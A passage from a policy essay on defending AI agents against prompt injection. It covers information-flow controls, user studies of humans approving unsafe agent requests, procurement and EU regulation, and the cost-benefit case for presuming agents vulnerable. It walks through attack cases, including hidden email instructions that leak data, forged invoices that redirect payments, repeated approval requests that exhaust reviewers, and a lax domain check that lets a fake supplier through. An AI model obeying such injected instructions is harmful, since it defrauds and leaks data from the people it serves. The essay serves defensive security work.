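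Labels can solve Alice's case if her number comes from an address book that only the user can edit. They are less useful when the content determines the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who tells an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can fix its steps in advance, but the email still determines what it searches for and sends. Hidden text could make it add confidential information, perhaps in invisible characters.

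The usual reply is that many business tasks follow a fixed sequence of steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data choose its actions or their order. Foerster and colleagues found that computer tasks often depend less on what appears on the screen than they seem to.

This reply is convincing for invoices, but much less so for programming. The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose sees outside code only as a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. It cannot read the documentation or examples, which programmers would want it to use.

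Whether a vendor can rebut the presumption through design depends largely on the agent's job. Suppose an agent can read a company's customer database and send email. If it answers customers' questions about their own accounts, software can limit it to one customer's record and that customer's address, so it can't leak the whole database in one message. If it explores the database freely and writes to outside consultants, any such limit would keep it from doing its job, and the company would have to remove either its database access or its email tool.

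### How well do people catch unsafe requests?

Designers often leave the cases that software cannot decide to a person, so the system's security also depends on how well people judge those cases. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts had discouraging results, and other studies suggest that better prompts help but do not solve the problem.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. The study compared four ways of presenting the requests, half of which were unsafe. In the main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all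 look normal, and only the earlier steps show what is wrong.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

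Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The extra benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the study was small. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they probably paid more attention than they would at work. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while a finance clerk might see one forged invoice among thousands of genuine ones.

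Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on each action individually allowed about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group allowed about 60% of those actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when prompted. The two systems differed in other ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the worse result.

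Fatigue also leads people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A vendor should therefore not present a high approval rate as evidence that its agent behaves well.

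A hijacked agent can also keep requesting approval. If a reviewer approved 24% of unsafe requests and judged each one independently, the chance of at least one approval in ten requests would be 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94%. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval without any deterministic control failed against an attacker who repeated requests. They propose an "approval budget", under which software denies all requests after a set number. With a budget of two requests, the chance would fall to 42%, which is still far too high for a large payment.

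People review cases more reliably when they have few of them and can check each one independently. In the redesigned system, a clerk handling 50 changes of bank details a year would make about one phone call a week. If the software also blocks each change until the clerk has recorded the call, a tired clerk cannot approve it with one click. A dishonest or badly rushed clerk could still record a call that never happened.

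### What the guarantee depends on

A deterministic control always applies its rule, but the rule may be wrong. Girrens and Wang note that a mistaken policy can block safe work or allow an attack. If the accounts-payable policy limited each payment to £10,000 but not the total, a hijacked agent could make 100 payments of £9,000. Whoever writes the policy has to anticipate this, because the software enforces only what the policy contains.

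The code that checks and carries out each action also has to be sound. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 attack variants that would cause harm if a control let them through. A control that checked only which tool the agent was using let 27 through. Simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let six through. Limiting permissions to the user's task let one through. Some variants exploited small mistakes in the checks. For example, a check that an address ends in "supplier.com" would also accept "fakesupplier.com".

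In tests with two small open-weight models, the models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, and the strictest control let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The control therefore stopped most of the attacks after the model had failed, but a buyer should not assume that a deterministic control stops all of them.

The labels must also be accurate. The redesigned agent treats the supplier record as trusted, which is justified only if outsiders cannot change it. If suppliers can update their bank details through an online portal, a thief who takes over a supplier's account can redirect payments without sending the agent anything. The company would have to label those details untrusted until someone had confirmed them.

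The planner's inputs can be a weak point in systems such as CaMeL and SPA. A planner usually reads descriptions of the available tools, and a malicious tool's description could influence the plan. SPA can hide these descriptions and let the planner invent the tools it needs, but in that mode the agent completed only 14.1% of tasks, even without information-flow control. About three-quarters of the runs failed because the system could not match the invented tools to real ones. A more practical precaution is to use a small set of tools that the company has reviewed.

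A vendor can test most of these conditions without a language model. It can replace the model with a program that sends the payment system every request a thief might want to make, including badly formed ones, and publish what the system accepted. The results don't depend on how persuasive the attacks are. The vendor should also list everyone who can edit the policy, the orders and the supplier record, since each could defeat the control.

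If that evidence holds up, the company can reasonably let the accounts-payable agent pay matched orders without supervision, even if its model is easy to deceive. The presumption would still apply to everything else the agent might do. For example, if the vendor later let the agent write its own replies to suppliers, the evidence about payments would not show that those replies were safe.

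## Could procurement rules, regulation or standards carry the default?

A vendor can produce good evidence for letting an accounts-payable agent pay matched orders, but it has little reason to do so unless somebody requires it. By December 2026, public buyers, regulators and insurers could require parts of that evidence. None of the main instruments treats a covered agent as insecure by default, though some would need only small changes to do so.

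### US agencies approve a system before they use it

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. Companies generally need its approval before federal agencies can use their services, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

FedRAMP calls its approval a certification to avoid confusion with an Authorization to Operate. A federal agency grants that authorization separately, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP's (2026) rules for agencies, in force since July, require an agency to complete its own authorization before using a certified service. A company selling a cloud-based invoice agent would therefore have to satisfy FedRAMP, usually with a report from an independent assessor. Then the agency's staff would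 have to satisfy the official who accepts the risk. Missing evidence counts against deployment at both stages, as it would under the strongest version of the presumption of vulnerability.

However, the same rules include the opposite default, which they call a presumption of adequacy. An agency must not demand more security evidence from a certified provider than FedRAMP does, unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. This saves a provider from answering the same questions for every agency. The default makes sense for a data centre that serves all agencies in the same way, but less sense for an agent, because the harm a hijacked agent can do depends on the tools and logins each agency connects to it.

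An agency could probably show that it needs injection tests by citing the published attack success rates. The restriction also covers only what the agency demands from the provider, and leaves the agency free to test its own installation and to withhold a payment login from the agent. But the rules contain no separate step for granting credentials to an agent, so a cautious official would have to add one.

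#### What a certified provider has to show

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the outcomes that providers must demonstrate. Each user or device should reach only the resources it needs. Software accounts should get privileges only when they need them, and the provider should disable or secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity. These are useful limits on an agent's login, but an invoice agent could satisfy all of them and still be tricked into paying a thief, because a confused deputy uses authority that it legitimately holds.

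Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that providers now largely define and justify their own security methods. A vendor could therefore argue that its payment software rejects unconfirmed accounts. Another could submit a much weaker argument, and the result would depend on how well the assessor understood prompt injection.

FedRAMP's definitions fit agents better than its indicators do. FedRAMP (2026) counts a weakness as internet-reachable if something from the public internet could trigger it, even in a system with no direct internet connection. This covers weaknesses in an agent that reads outsiders' email behind a company firewall. A vulnerability is "fully mitigated" if it still exists but the chance of exploitation, or the impact on agencies, has become negligible. An invoice agent with an easily deceived model could meet that definition if the payment software made the deception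 harmless. Without such a control, the weakness would be an "accepted vulnerability", one that the provider does not intend to fix completely.

If nobody knows how badly an event would affect customers, FedRAMP presumes under its definitions that the effect is debilitating "until proven otherwise". FedRAMP also does not accept generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state, so a vendor could not use its agent's account of its actions as proof that a control worked.

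US law defines a security vulnerability broadly, as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. FedRAMP could apply this definition to AI agents without a new body of rules, by issuing a short notice that susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability in any covered agent.

#### How fast FedRAMP moves

FedRAMP released its current rules in June 2026. Its faster certification route, called 20x, opened on 3 August for Class A, which offers the least assurance, and on 31 August for Classes B and C (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). The first full Class C certification under 20x followed on 2 November (FedRAMP changelog, 2026). The rules will stay in effect until the end of 2028, and FedRAMP (2026) announced in May that some would become mandatory only in late 2027.

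There is also pressure to approve AI products quickly. In August 2025, GSA (2025), which does much of the US government's buying, announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services that could meet its pilot requirements within two months. A demanding test for agents would slow approval.

Under one existing rule, agencies should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. An agency could give an AI agent a similar trial period, limiting its privileges for a year while the vendor collects evidence to justify expanding them.

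### Federal contracts let the government test and suspend

In October 2026 GSA began using a contract clause written for language models. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that it covers chatbots, agentic systems and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service. The contractor must document how it vetted its subcontractors and report a material violation within 72 hours. If compliance depends on how the customer configures the model, the contractor must supply guidance and the technical means to comply.

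Under the GSA policy, as quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments of the model for safety and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. After a termination for cause, the contractor owes part of the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

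These powers let an agency start using an invoice agent and look for problems afterwards. A presumption of vulnerability would instead require the contractor to show beforehand that the agent resists injection. The clause would need only one more sentence to require this, stating that the contractor receives no credentials for consequential actions until the agency has accepted its evidence.

The duty to report changes is also weak. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially reduces the model's safeguards or performance. The contractor decides whether a change qualifies, so one that believes its new model is safer has nothing to report. Yet Claude Mythos 5 was much easier to hijack in a browser than in coding tests, so a new model that is safer on average may still be less safe than the old one for a particular agency's task. A rule for agents should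 require notice of every change of model, including apparent improvements.

In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private companies copy another part of the clause, which combines notice of a model change, access to the successor model, and testing by the buyer. Zava acknowledges that a small company will not have GSA's bargaining power. It may still be able to choose a vendor that already offers these terms.

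GSA moved quickly by the standards of public rulemaking. GSA (2026) requested comments on a draft in June, and the clause took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved to see the clause finished but still worried about how it would work.

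The clause applies only when the government buys AI. If a contractor uses an agent to pay its own suppliers, the clause normally does not apply, even if most of the contractor's income comes from the government.

### Australia's authorising officers

The Australian government's *Information Security Manual* similarly tells each system's owner to obtain authorisation to operate from an authorising officer, who decides whether to accept the security risks. The owner of an invoice agent therefore has to make the case for it before deployment.

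The officer can accept a large risk on little evidence, because the manual lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Australia's cyber security agency was one of the six that advised using agents only for low-risk tasks. One officer could apply that advice by refusing to authorise a payment login, while another could read the same advice and approve the login. A model rule would require both officers to ask for the same minimum evidence.

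### The EU's AI Act covers only some agents, from late 2027

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. An invoice with hidden instructions fits the description of the second attack well, though the article does not name prompt injection.

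These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

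Most office agents will remain outside Article 15 even then. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, but paying suppliers isn't one of them. An agent that screens job applications would probably be covered, and an applicant could easily hide instructions in a CV. Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so the boundary isn't settled yet.

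For most stand-alone uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. National authorities can check afterwards. They received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement depends on each country having set up its authority.

#### A presumption in the provider's favour

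The AI Act has its own presumption, the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard may presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

The two presumptions can work together. A covered agent would be presumed insecure until it met the standard, and the burden of proof would then move to anyone who doubted its security. The result would depend on what the standard required. If it required only a documented testing process, a vendor could gain legal protection by documenting poor tests. A standard that required a stated worst outcome, a control outside the model and results from adaptive attackers would come close to providing the evidence a careful buyer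 would want.

Data Protection Report notes that the delay gives Europe's standardisation committee time to publish the standards. This makes 2027 a good time to argue about what the standards should require of agents.

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products than Article 15, because it applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must, based on a risk assessment, deliver products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with a secure default configuration.

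Prompt injection is well known in the industry. If susceptibility to it counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, a manufacturer arguably could not sell any covered agent, since no current model can guarantee resistance. The EU's lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend such a ban. But if susceptibility never counts, a manufacturer could ignore the best-known weakness in its product.

The Act's definitions suggest a more sensible reading. A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Those conditions include the software around the model. An agent that treats a forged invoice as genuine has a weakness, but a thief cannot use it effectively to redirect money if the payment software rejects the account on the invoice. If the agent can make payments directly, the weakness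 is an exploitable vulnerability. On this reading, the manufacturer would rebut the charge with the same design evidence it would use against a presumption of vulnerability.

Industry practice supports treating at least specific injection flaws as vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. A manufacturer that knew of a similar working attack on its product and sold it unchanged would have trouble arguing that the product had no known exploitable vulnerability. It is harder to predict how an authority or court would treat an agent that nobody had yet attacked successfully.

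The duty on default settings could be more useful in everyday cases. A manufacturer could comply by shipping an agent that drafts payments but can't release them until the customer turns that ability on. A regulator might ask about settings like OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which ChatGPT users have to turn on themselves. For a product made to order, the manufacturer and a business customer can agree to different defaults.

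The Act generally leaves out services that customers use only through a website, so vendors could avoid it by offering their agents that way. It does cover online processing when a product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act would normally cover an agent installed on a programmer's laptop, but it might not cover an invoice agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers.

Part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. If authorities accept that these reports should cover prompt injections, the reports could provide some of the missing data on how often criminals attack agents.

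### Courts may presume a defect after harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Someone who claims compensation normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 lets the court presume a defect in certain conditions:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
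- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty because of the product's technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule about missing evidence gives a vendor a good reason to keep its test results, including the bad ones. The rule about safety requirements could give the Cyber Resilience Act a second means of enforcement, since a breach of the Act's duties might help an injured person win in court.

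But a company whose invoice agent paid a thief could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim for injury, damage to property that isn't solely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A customer who lost savings because a bank's hijacked assistant sent her to a phishing page would probably also fail, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It fits better when an agent on a home computer obeys instructions on a web page and deletes the family's photographs.

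This presumption also applies only after an attack, when it determines who pays. It affects deployment only if vendors expect enough claims that they change what they sell.

### Standards describe good practice without setting a pass mark

ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 as TS 104 223 and has since turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements are based on a British government code of practice and cover an AI system from design to retirement. Developers must test a system's security before release. If the system interacts with other systems, its developers and operator must limit its permissions to what it needs and assess the risk of granting them.

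A buyer could already require EN 304 223 in a contract, which would rule out giving an invoice agent an administrator's login. The standard would not settle whether completing 300 test scenarios without a failure is enough to let the agent pay £20,000 unsupervised. A European Standard also creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission lists it under a particular law.

In the United States, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI systems in August 2025, including some for single agents and groups of agents. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the government's existing catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents. In a public comment calling for this work to address attacks, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, listed indirect prompt injection among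 the strategic risks (FDD (2026)).

NIST's standards do not bind private companies, but federal procurement could push them to follow an overlay. Federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53, and FedRAMP links its indicators to SP 800-53 controls. If NIST wrote a control requiring software outside the model to authorise each consequential action, FedRAMP could add it to the indicator on least privilege, and authorizing officials would expect to see it.

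### Certifiers and insurers

Private schemes can move faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, runs a certification standard called AIUC-1, which covers areas including security, privacy and reliability. Outside testers attack the agent at least every quarter and the certificate lasts a year, a schedule that suits products that change often.

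A certificate linked to insurance has an advantage over an ordinary audit, because an insurer that accepts weak evidence will eventually pay claims as a result. The incentive to demand strong evidence is weaker while claims are rare and the certifier is trying to attract customers. A buyer should ask for the test report as well as the certificate, to check the number of attempts, the scenarios, and whether the tested agent had the same tools as the one being bought.

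Insurers already use conditions to control payment fraud. Many policies that cover companies tricked into paying a thief pay out only if an employee confirmed any change of bank details, for example by phoning a known number. The redesigned invoice agent depends on the same call. A company should still check the wording, because a policy that covers deception of an "employee" may not cover deception of an agent.

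Some insurers have instead chosen not to cover generative AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude it from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the US market. An exclusion resembles a presumption of vulnerability that nobody can rebut. Insurers would be more useful if they offered cover at a stated price to companies that can show certain controls, because vendors would then know what evidence is worth producing.

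### A rule that a buyer could use now

The following rule combines the strongest features of these instruments. It is short enough for a contract or an agency's authorization policy.

| Part of the rule | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent reads untrusted input, can use tools, and either holds credentials or has private data in its context |
| Withheld at first | Any power to move money, send data to outsiders, delete records or change permissions without a person's approval |
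| Rebuttal | An assurance case for each withheld power, stating the worst loss, what limits it, and the results of every relevant test |
| Judge | A named official at the buyer who is not responsible for the project's deadlines, with an independent assessor for losses above a set amount |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change to the tools, permissions, policies or trusted records that the case relies on |
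| Expiry of test results | After three months, or on any change of model |
| Suspension | Immediately after a confirmed compromise, until the judge accepts the fix |

The trigger adds access to private data to the definition of a covered agent, so the rule also applies to assistants such as Claude's chat with web access. The rule withholds only particular powers, so when an approval expires, the agent goes back to preparing drafts and the company can keep processing invoices. This should reduce the temptation to extend an approval without looking at the evidence.

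The kind of evidence a company needs before granting an agent a power depends on the possible loss. Suppose the company expects A attacks a year, testing gives an upper bound of u on the attack success rate, and each compromise could cost L. Test results alone are enough if A × u × L is below the average annual loss that the company accepts. With 100 attacks a year and an accepted loss of £20,000, if a power could leak a database at a cost of £5 million, the bound must be below 1 in 25,000. Showing that takes about 75,000 test scenarios with no successful attack. No tester is likely to find that many, so the company should grant the power only if a deterministic control limits the loss.

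The vendor can pay the independent assessor, but the buyer should choose the assessor and insist that they see every test, including the failures. For the components, the buyer can ask for the approved tool list and software inventory that, according to TechInformed, the six agencies recommend.

### The accounts-payable agent at two levels

The company could apply the rule to its invoice agent in two stages. At the lower level, the agent drafts payments and a clerk releases them. At the higher level, the redesigned system pays matched orders by itself.

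| Part of the case | Drafts payments | Pays matched orders |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | No email can release money or send company data outside without a clerk's approval | No email can send money to an unconfirmed account or pay more than an approved order |
| Argument | The agent's login can create drafts but cannot release them, and the network blocks outgoing messages | The model has no login, and ordinary software pays only matched orders to accounts in the supplier record |
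| Evidence | The login's permissions, failed attempts to release money or send data with it, and the share of planted forgeries that clerks caught | The payment software's response to a program that sends every kind of hostile request, a list of everyone who can edit orders or suppliers, and a check of the telephone records |
| Residual risk | A clerk approves a forged draft | The company pays an order early, a supplier overcharges, or a clerk confirms a thief's account |
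| What ends the approval | A new permission or a new way to send data out | A new tool, a change to the matching rules, or a portal where suppliers edit their own bank details |

Whether the lower level is safer depends on the clerks. Suppose thieves send 100 forged invoices a year and the agent turns 3.1% of them into drafts, the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's July benchmark. If clerks approve 24% of those drafts, as reviewers did with the best prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, the company will pay a thief about three times in four years. Both rates come from other tasks, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The judge should require the payment software to reject unconfirmed accounts at the lower level too, since the control is just as useful when a person approves the payment.

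At the higher level, the risk depends mainly on how reliably clerks make the checking calls, rather than on the model. The company receives about 50 changes of bank details a year. If two are fraudulent and a clerk fails to make a proper call one time in 20, a thief's account will enter the supplier record about once in ten years. If the company limited payments to any newly changed account to £10,000 in total until the real supplier confirmed receiving a payment, the average loss would be at most £1,000 a year.

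An assessor should try to defeat the argument as well as read it. She might email the clerks a false change of details with a telephone number in the signature, and see whether they call that number or the one on file. If two clerks out of ten call the number in the email, the company has to change the process, for example by having the software display only the number on file. The higher approval should wait until a second trial goes better.

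Changing the model matters mainly at the lower level, where a new model could send the clerks many more forgeries, so the company would want fresh test results there.

### Which instrument should come first?

The instruments differ in how soon they could carry this rule and in how easily a vendor or buyer could avoid it.

| Instrument | Speed | Reach | Enforcement | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
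| GSA's contract clause | In force since October 2026 | AI that GSA's customers buy | Suspension or termination | Decide that a change is not material |
| FedRAMP and agency authorization | In force, with some rules mandatory only from late 2027 | Cloud services for US agencies | No use without approval | Obtain certification, then connect more tools |
| AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk uses in the EU | Fines and removal from the market | Argue that the use is not high-risk |
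| Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties from December 2027 | Most connected products sold in the EU | Fines and removal from the market | Offer the agent only as a web service |
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Harm to private individuals | Compensation after harm | Sell only for business use |
| ETSI and NIST standards | ETSI's is available, and NIST's agent work is recent | Anyone who adopts them | None without a contract or law | Do not adopt them |
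| AIUC-1 | Available | Vendors that pay for it | Loss of the certificate | Certify a narrow configuration |
| Insurance conditions | At the next renewal | Insured companies | Refusal of a claim | Go without cover |

Buyers' contracts and authorization policies are the best place to start. They apply to the finished agent, with its actual tools and credentials, and the buyer can enforce the default by not issuing a login. GSA went from its June draft to a working clause in four months, while the AI Act's cybersecurity duties will apply more than three years after the Act became law. Buyers can also update contracts as attacks change.

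Contracts work less well for small companies, because they have to accept the terms a vendor offers. Large public buyers can help by requiring vendors to produce an assurance case that other customers may read. Once a vendor has written one for a federal agency, giving a version to a small manufacturer costs little. A harmonised standard could later make the same evidence a condition of sale in the EU, and vendors that produced it would gain a presumption of conformity.

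Whether procurement terms, regulation or a standard contains the rule, people will try to design agents to avoid triggering it. A vendor could split the invoice agent into one agent that reads email but has no credentials and another that holds the payment login and reads only the first agent's notes. A narrow reading of the rule would cover neither agent, but a thief's instructions could still pass from the first to the second in the notes. The rule should therefore treat connected agents as one system, and treat the notes as untrusted unless ordinary software has checked them, as it does in the redesigned invoice agent.

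## Is the default worth its cost?

A company that applies this rule pays for assessors and staff time, and gets less work out of the agent while it waits. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage a hijacked agent could do, so the company could sensibly demand a full case for one agent and very little for another.

### A simple test

The default is worth its cost if P × s × L exceeds C + D. P is the yearly chance of a damaging compromise, L is the loss it would cause, and s is the share of that loss that the evidence requirement prevents. C is the yearly cost of the evidence, and D is the benefit lost to delay.

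There are almost no reliable figures for these quantities, so the numbers below are invented. The first agent books appointments from customers' emails. The second is the accounts-payable agent with no outside control on where it sends money. For three months, while its vendor gathers evidence, the second agent drafts payments for clerks to release, which costs the company £4,000 a month in lost savings.

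| | Booking agent | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a damaging compromise (P) | 20% | 20% |
| Loss (L) | £5,000 | £600,000 |
| Share of the loss prevented (s) | 50% | 70% |
| Average loss prevented per year | £500 | £84,000 |
| Cost of evidence (C) | £8,000 | £30,000 |
| Benefit lost to delay (D) | £4,000 | £12,000 |
| Is the requirement worth it? | No | Yes |

The answer for the accounts-payable agent could easily change. The requirement would cost more than it saved if the chance of a compromise were below 10%, if the requirement prevented less than 35% of the loss, or if full automation saved £20,000 a month instead of £4,000.

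For the booking agent, the requirement would not be worth its cost even if a compromise were certain every year, because it would prevent only £2,500 of losses. It becomes worth its cost if the vendor produces the evidence once for all customers. A £200,000 assurance case shared among 5,000 customers costs £40 each. If each customer spends another £300 checking that its own settings match, and doesn't have to wait, the total of £340 is less than the £500 saved.

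The share prevented is probably the easiest number to get wrong, because it depends on what the company would have done anyway. A careful finance department might make the payment system reject unconfirmed accounts even without the requirement, which would then add little except cost.

The test's result also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of leaking customers' data, which would cost the company £50,000 and its customers £2 million. With the same 70% share and a total cost of £42,000, the requirement saves the company only £1,750 a year, so the company would not adopt it voluntarily. The combined saving for the company and its customers is £71,750. This is the best argument for putting the default in law, since buyers' contracts mainly protect buyers.

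#### When nobody knows the chance

Avoiding ruin may be worth more to a company than the average loss it prevents. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) compares a certain loss of $20 with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses slightly less on average, but most people would take the certain loss, and the same preference leads them to buy insurance.

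A harder problem is that nobody knows whether P is 1% or 20% for a typical invoice agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner for such cases, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He recommends this only under four conditions:

- The probabilities are unknown or very unreliable.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
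- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

An agent that answers questions about orders might meet all four of Gardiner's conditions. It can do nearly the same job with one customer's record as with the whole database, and a leak of the database could put the company out of business, so the company can refuse the wider access without estimating P. An assistant for an executive's inbox fails the second condition, because most of its value comes from the access that makes it dangerous. Somebody still has to estimate the chance of an attack in that case. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions pick out relatively easy decisions, on which many other rules would agree.

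### Case-by-case risk management

The Frontier Model Forum wants deployers to weigh security against usability for each use, and thinks guidance should match the parts of the system that each party controls. The case for this approach is that the deployer knows most of the numbers in the test. Only the company knows what its invoice agent can reach and how much time that agent saves. A general default would make the company ask the same questions about the booking agent, where the answer is obvious.

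Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, takes a similar view of AI browsers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. He prefers to assess the AI services behind each browser, which would allow "measured adoption".

A graded presumption, like case-by-case management, involves assessing each agent separately, so the two policies differ mainly when the assessment is missing or inconclusive. In that situation, case-by-case management lets the company deploy the agent, which gives a vendor a reason not to look for vulnerabilities.

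American chemical regulation shows what can happen when a lack of safety data favours the seller. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Noah Sachs, 2011) reports that after 35 years, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals introduced into commerce. The Environmental Protection Agency had used its main power to restrict just five. Ordering a manufacturer to test a chemical took the agency two to ten years. Congress amended the law in 2016.

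The European Union reversed the burden of proof in its chemicals law, REACH. Manufacturers must submit basic toxicity data for any chemical they make or import in quantities of ten tonnes or more before they can sell it there. Sachs argues that such a rule gives companies a profit motive to study their own products.

The comparison with chemicals is weaker when an agent's owner bears the loss. A chemical may injure strangers decades later, but a company whose agent pays a thief loses its own money, so it has a good reason to ask about the agent's risks before deploying it. The comparison fits much better when the victims are customers whose data the agent leaked.

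### Liability after harm

Another approach is to let companies deploy what they like and make them pay for the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does a version of this for consumers. The great advantage of this approach is that nobody spends anything on agents that never cause harm, and the companies that know most about a product choose how to make it safe.

Sachs, who defends strict precaution, accepts that lawsuits and contracts often work well for distinct risks that affect few people. An invoice agent that pays a thief fits this description. The company knows how much it lost and who sold it the agent, and the contract can specify who covers the loss.

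Liability works badly when harm is spread thinly, when its cause is hard to trace, or when the company responsible cannot pay. The theft of a supplier list may involve all three. People may not notice the theft, and if a small vendor's agent leaks a database and causes £5 million in losses, the vendor will probably go bankrupt before it compensates everyone.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage testing, since future claimants can use research into a product's dangers as evidence. The EU directive's rule on withheld evidence only partly counters this, because a manufacturer that never tested its agent has no results to withhold.

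### Mandatory incident reporting

A duty to report attacks would cost little and would not delay deployment. It would also supply the probability of a compromise, which every other policy lacks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already imposes such a duty, though it may not cover every prompt injection.

Reporting alone protects only later targets, and it depends on companies noticing attacks. A company that keeps poor logs will have less to report than a careful one, so regulators should not treat a low number of reports as proof of security.

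Reports would be most useful alongside the presumption, because they could show when to relax or tighten it. If two years of good data put the yearly chance for agents like the one in the table at 1%, the evidence requirement would prevent only £4,200 of losses a year, and the company should drop it or find a much cheaper version. If the data showed a 40% chance, a tougher requirement might be worth paying for.

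### Is precaution self-defeating?

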